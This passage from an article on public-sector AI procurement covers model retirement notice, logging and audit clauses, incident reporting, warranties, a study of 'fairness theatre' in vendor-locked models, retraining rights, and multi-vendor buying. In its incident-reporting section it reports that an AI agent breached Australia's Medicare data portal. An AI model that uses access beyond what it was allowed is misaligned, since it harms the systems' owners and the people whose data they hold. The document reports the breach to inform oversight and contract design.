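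Three caseworkers who need seven working days to mark 1,000 summaries could finish within either period. Fifteen days would leave them about four working days to find out why any summaries were wrong, which is little time if the cause is in somebody else's software.

Many contractors don't control when a model is retired. If a developer retires one, the contractor has to tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. The agency's notice therefore depends on the developer. On 30 September, Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, so an agency buying through an integrator would still have had more than seven weeks. However, OpenAI had scheduled its own testing service, Evals, to shut down the same day, so an agency that had built its tests on that service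 would have had to move them before it could use them on a new model.

A model or system can also change without getting a new name. When a contractor notices a harmful change, its notice to the agency has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the bad effects it found. The agency can reduce the contractor's temptation not to look for such changes by keeping 200 files the contractor has never seen and running them through the system every month. If the results worsen suddenly and no notice has arrived, the agency has good reason to question the contractor.

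### Logs and audits

For AI agents, GSA's clause requires a summary of the steps the system took, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The summary is expressly "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it could still show whether the integrator's software or the model dropped a diagnosis.

The duty covers only what the system already records. If a system lacks a required function, the contractor may offer a temporary substitute and make best efforts to build the missing function. Zava sensibly advises buyers to pull one such summary during a pilot and see what is missing.

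European public bodies can base their contracts on model clauses, which a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025 to fit the EU's AI Act. The clauses come in a full version for systems that the Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the contract, build in automatic logging and cooperate with audits by the public body or an auditor it appoints. The supplier must also help the public body explain to a person how the system contributed to a decision about them. These explanations can reveal some failures to the people with most reason to look for them. For example, a claimant who learns what the tool considered can notice that it left out an illness.

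The clauses are voluntary, and they leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract. They bind only the supplier that signs them, and an integrator may be unable to explain a model that another company trained. Earlier research reviewed in *Fairness Theatre* found that audit rights often achieve little because the systems are complex and vendors restrict access. Before signing, a buyer should therefore specify which records it will want and who will read them.

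### Who has to report an incident?

The Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. For about three months, the people running the portal had no warning to prompt them to check what the agent had reached, close the gap or look for other agents exploiting the same gap.

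A purchasing contract would not have helped, because the government was the injured party, not OpenAI's customer. Only a law, or a promise OpenAI made to somebody else, could have required it to tell the Australians. The case is still relevant to customers, because an agency about to give a similar agent access to its computers would want to know about the breach, even though none of the agency's own data was involved.

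GSA's rules only partly meet that need. The June draft required contractors to report incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup, which summarises federal contracting news. The final clause gives them 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself. An agent's intrusion into a stranger's website may not violate anything in the agency's contract. An agency could ask for a broader term requiring the developer to report any serious incident involving the same model, wherever it happened. Developers would probably want to report only confirmed incidents, which would be reasonable if the contract also set a deadline for confirming them.

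Requirements for agencies to report to developers are weaker still. Vought suggests that agencies consider terms for collecting user feedback to help the vendor improve the system, but nothing in M-25-22 requires an agency to tell a developer that its model has failed. A contract could require the benefits agency to report confirmed omissions every month, which would also make the agency start counting them.

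### Paying for failures

Either side's carelessness can cause a failure that the other can't trace, so a warranty works best when it covers something both sides can measure. The benefits agency and its vendor might agree that the tool's summaries will omit a diagnosis in at most 1% of files. Each month the agency would draw 200 files at random, have caseworkers check the summaries against them, and reduce its payment if they found five or more omissions.

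A tool that omitted a diagnosis in exactly 1% of files, the limit, would wrongly trigger the deduction in about 5% of months. At 3%, it would trigger the deduction in about 72% of months and have only an 8% chance of avoiding it two months in a row. Marking the summaries would take about 33 hours a month at ten minutes each. The vendor would need to see the failed cases, or have a neutral person mark them again, because the agency saves money whenever it finds a fifth omission.

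This warranty covers the tool's accuracy on an ordinary month's files. It doesn't cover a caseworker who ignores a correct summary, or a rare disaster, which would hardly ever show up in 200 files.

Liability for bigger losses depends on proof of who caused them, and vendors try to limit it in advance. Under GSA's clause, if the government ends an order because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value towards removing the system, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order. The cap reduces the risk for a small vendor, but an agency that has built the tool into its case management system might spend far more than that removing it.

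Insurance can make a small vendor's promise to pay more believable. The insurer lacks the same information as everyone else, so it has to set a price without knowing how sound the model is or how carefully the agency will use it. But because its own money is at stake, it has a reason to demand logs, tests or an audit before it offers cover. An agency could ask to see what the insurer required, since it would learn very little from a policy issued on the basis of a short questionnaire.

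### Correcting a model from outside

An agency that finds a fault may be unable to fix it. *Fairness Theatre*, published in September 2026 by researchers in Toronto and Atlanta, tested how much an institution can correct when a vendor controls the model. The researchers studied early warning systems, which predict which college students are likely to drop out so that advisers can contact them. They argue that when a college buys such a system, the vendor knows how the model works and the college knows its students, but the contract keeps each side from using the other's knowledge in its decisions.

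The researchers had the records of 168,550 new students at a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, so they built one of the same general type and treated it as locked. They applied six published methods for making predictions fairer without changing the model, and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had held back.

Before any correction, the model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. Two of the correction methods widened this gap because the researchers' versions assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged. One of them changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Among international students who went on to fail or leave, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, and advisers would have had no reason to call those students.

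A third method nearly closed a gap between men and women in how often the system recognised students who would succeed, but it did so by predicting success for almost everyone. As a result, the system missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. A fourth method gave every group a similar rate of predicted success, but flagged about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have had about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The remaining two methods changed little. The researchers call corrections "fairness theatre" when they improve the figures on a dashboard but leave students no better off.

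Local knowledge helped one of the two misdirected methods. When the researchers set it to favour domestic students, the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to about nine, but the system then missed more struggling domestic students. The same setting changed none of the other method's predictions.

The study covers one college. The researchers could not check how closely their model's predictions matched the vendor's, and they did not compare their results with those of a college that was free to retrain its model. Some of the trade-offs would have remained even with retraining, because no method can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once when groups succeed at different rates. The results are good evidence that adjusting a model's output is a poor substitute for changing the model, but weaker evidence that changing it would have solved the problem. The researchers recommend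 contracts with regular audits, remedies when disparities pass an agreed limit, and a right to retraining when the institution's circumstances change.

### Who may retrain the model?

The Pentagon badly wants the right to retrain the models it buys. A model that recognises vehicles in drone footage may need retraining when an enemy fields a new one, and the Pentagon has had trouble maintaining aircraft for which it did not hold the technical data. In August 2025 it published a 15-page guide to intellectual property in AI programmes, in which Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* counts nine references to retraining. The guide's goals include keeping systems running "without contractor dependence or vendor lock".

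To retrain a model, the Pentagon would need a licence to change it, a copy of the weights and probably some of the training data or records. A developer might refuse, charge a large premium or attach restrictions that it would have trouble enforcing. If the Pentagon buys AI as a service that runs on the developer's computers, it may be unable to alter the model.

Trope criticises the guide for leaving open who will do the retraining and who will decide its purpose. According to the guide, access to the weights determines the "ability to modify the model's behavior". A developer may see this access as a way round any limits it has negotiated, since the Pentagon could retrain a reconnaissance model to pick targets. The Pentagon might be unable to describe its plans to a developer that lacks security clearances, which can take more than a year to obtain.

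Ordinary ownership rules do not solve this. Vought lists rights to "code and models produced in performance of a contract" as one protection against dependence on a vendor. But companies often customise a large model by training a small set of extra weights, which do nothing without the original. An agency could own the extra weights and still need the developer's permission to use them.

Retraining would also invalidate some of the evidence both sides had gathered, including the developer's test results, and a warranty would be hard to apply once the customer had changed the product. As one compromise, the developer's security-cleared engineers could retrain a copy on the agency's computers for a purpose named in the contract, and both sides could then repeat their tests. An agency that needs more freedom can use an open-weight model, but it may then have no developer to call when something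 goes wrong.

### Limits on use and the right to leave

GSA's March draft would have given the government a licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose", much like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule, and would have overridden a vendor's conflicting terms. The final clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. Even a use limit that isn't overridden is hard to enforce, because the developer would have to find out what the agency did. A limit is more useful to a developer if it can be applied by withholding something, as OpenAI does when it declines to supply models that run on a drone.

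Suspending use of a model requires less proof than any other remedy, at least for the government. GSA's clause lets the government "suspend use of the LLM at any time", so an agency that suspects a fault can stop using the model before it investigates. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problem.

A developer usually can't do the same. Standard federal contracts require a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" during a dispute, even if it believes the government has broken the agreement. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel its work on Project Maven when its employees objected. Stopping would also have damaged the performance record that officials consult before awarding new work. Google finished the contract and did not seek another. The Pentagon increasingly buys AI through more flexible agreements that need not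 contain these terms, so a developer can negotiate its own right to leave, as OpenAI did.

A contractor may still hold government data after a contract ends. GSA's clause requires contractors to delete that data permanently, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and to document the deletion, but the document is only another claim. M-25-22 permanently bans vendors from training public or commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent, but the agency can't inspect the next model's training records. It could plant a few invented claimants among its files and later ask the developer's public models about them. If a model reproduced the invented details, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but failure to reproduce them would prove little, because models do not reliably repeat their training data.

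### Does it help to buy from several developers?

An agency with a second supplier can leave the first more easily, and the first supplier knows this. Vought wants agencies to preserve that choice by insisting on data they can move, clear licences and transparent prices. The threat of leaving may also help an agency negotiate better logs or a longer testing period.

A second contract gives the buyer no information about the first vendor's model, however. The Pentagon has eight companies on its classified networks and must still check each company's claims. Every extra model needs its own tests, prompts and staff training, so an agency short of specialists may examine each model less closely than it would have examined a single one.

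Running two models on the same files produces some evidence, because when they disagree, at least one is wrong. But the comparison misses faults they share. In the imagined joint test of 1,000 files, the integrator's search software caused nine of the 12 omissions. A second developer's model using the same software would not receive those nine diagnoses either, so it could catch at most the other three.

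If an agency has several suppliers and one insists on limits or on reports of how its model performs, the agency can turn to a competitor that asks for neither. This protects the agency from having to accept one company's terms, but it can leave the agency with the suppliers that know least about how their models are performing.
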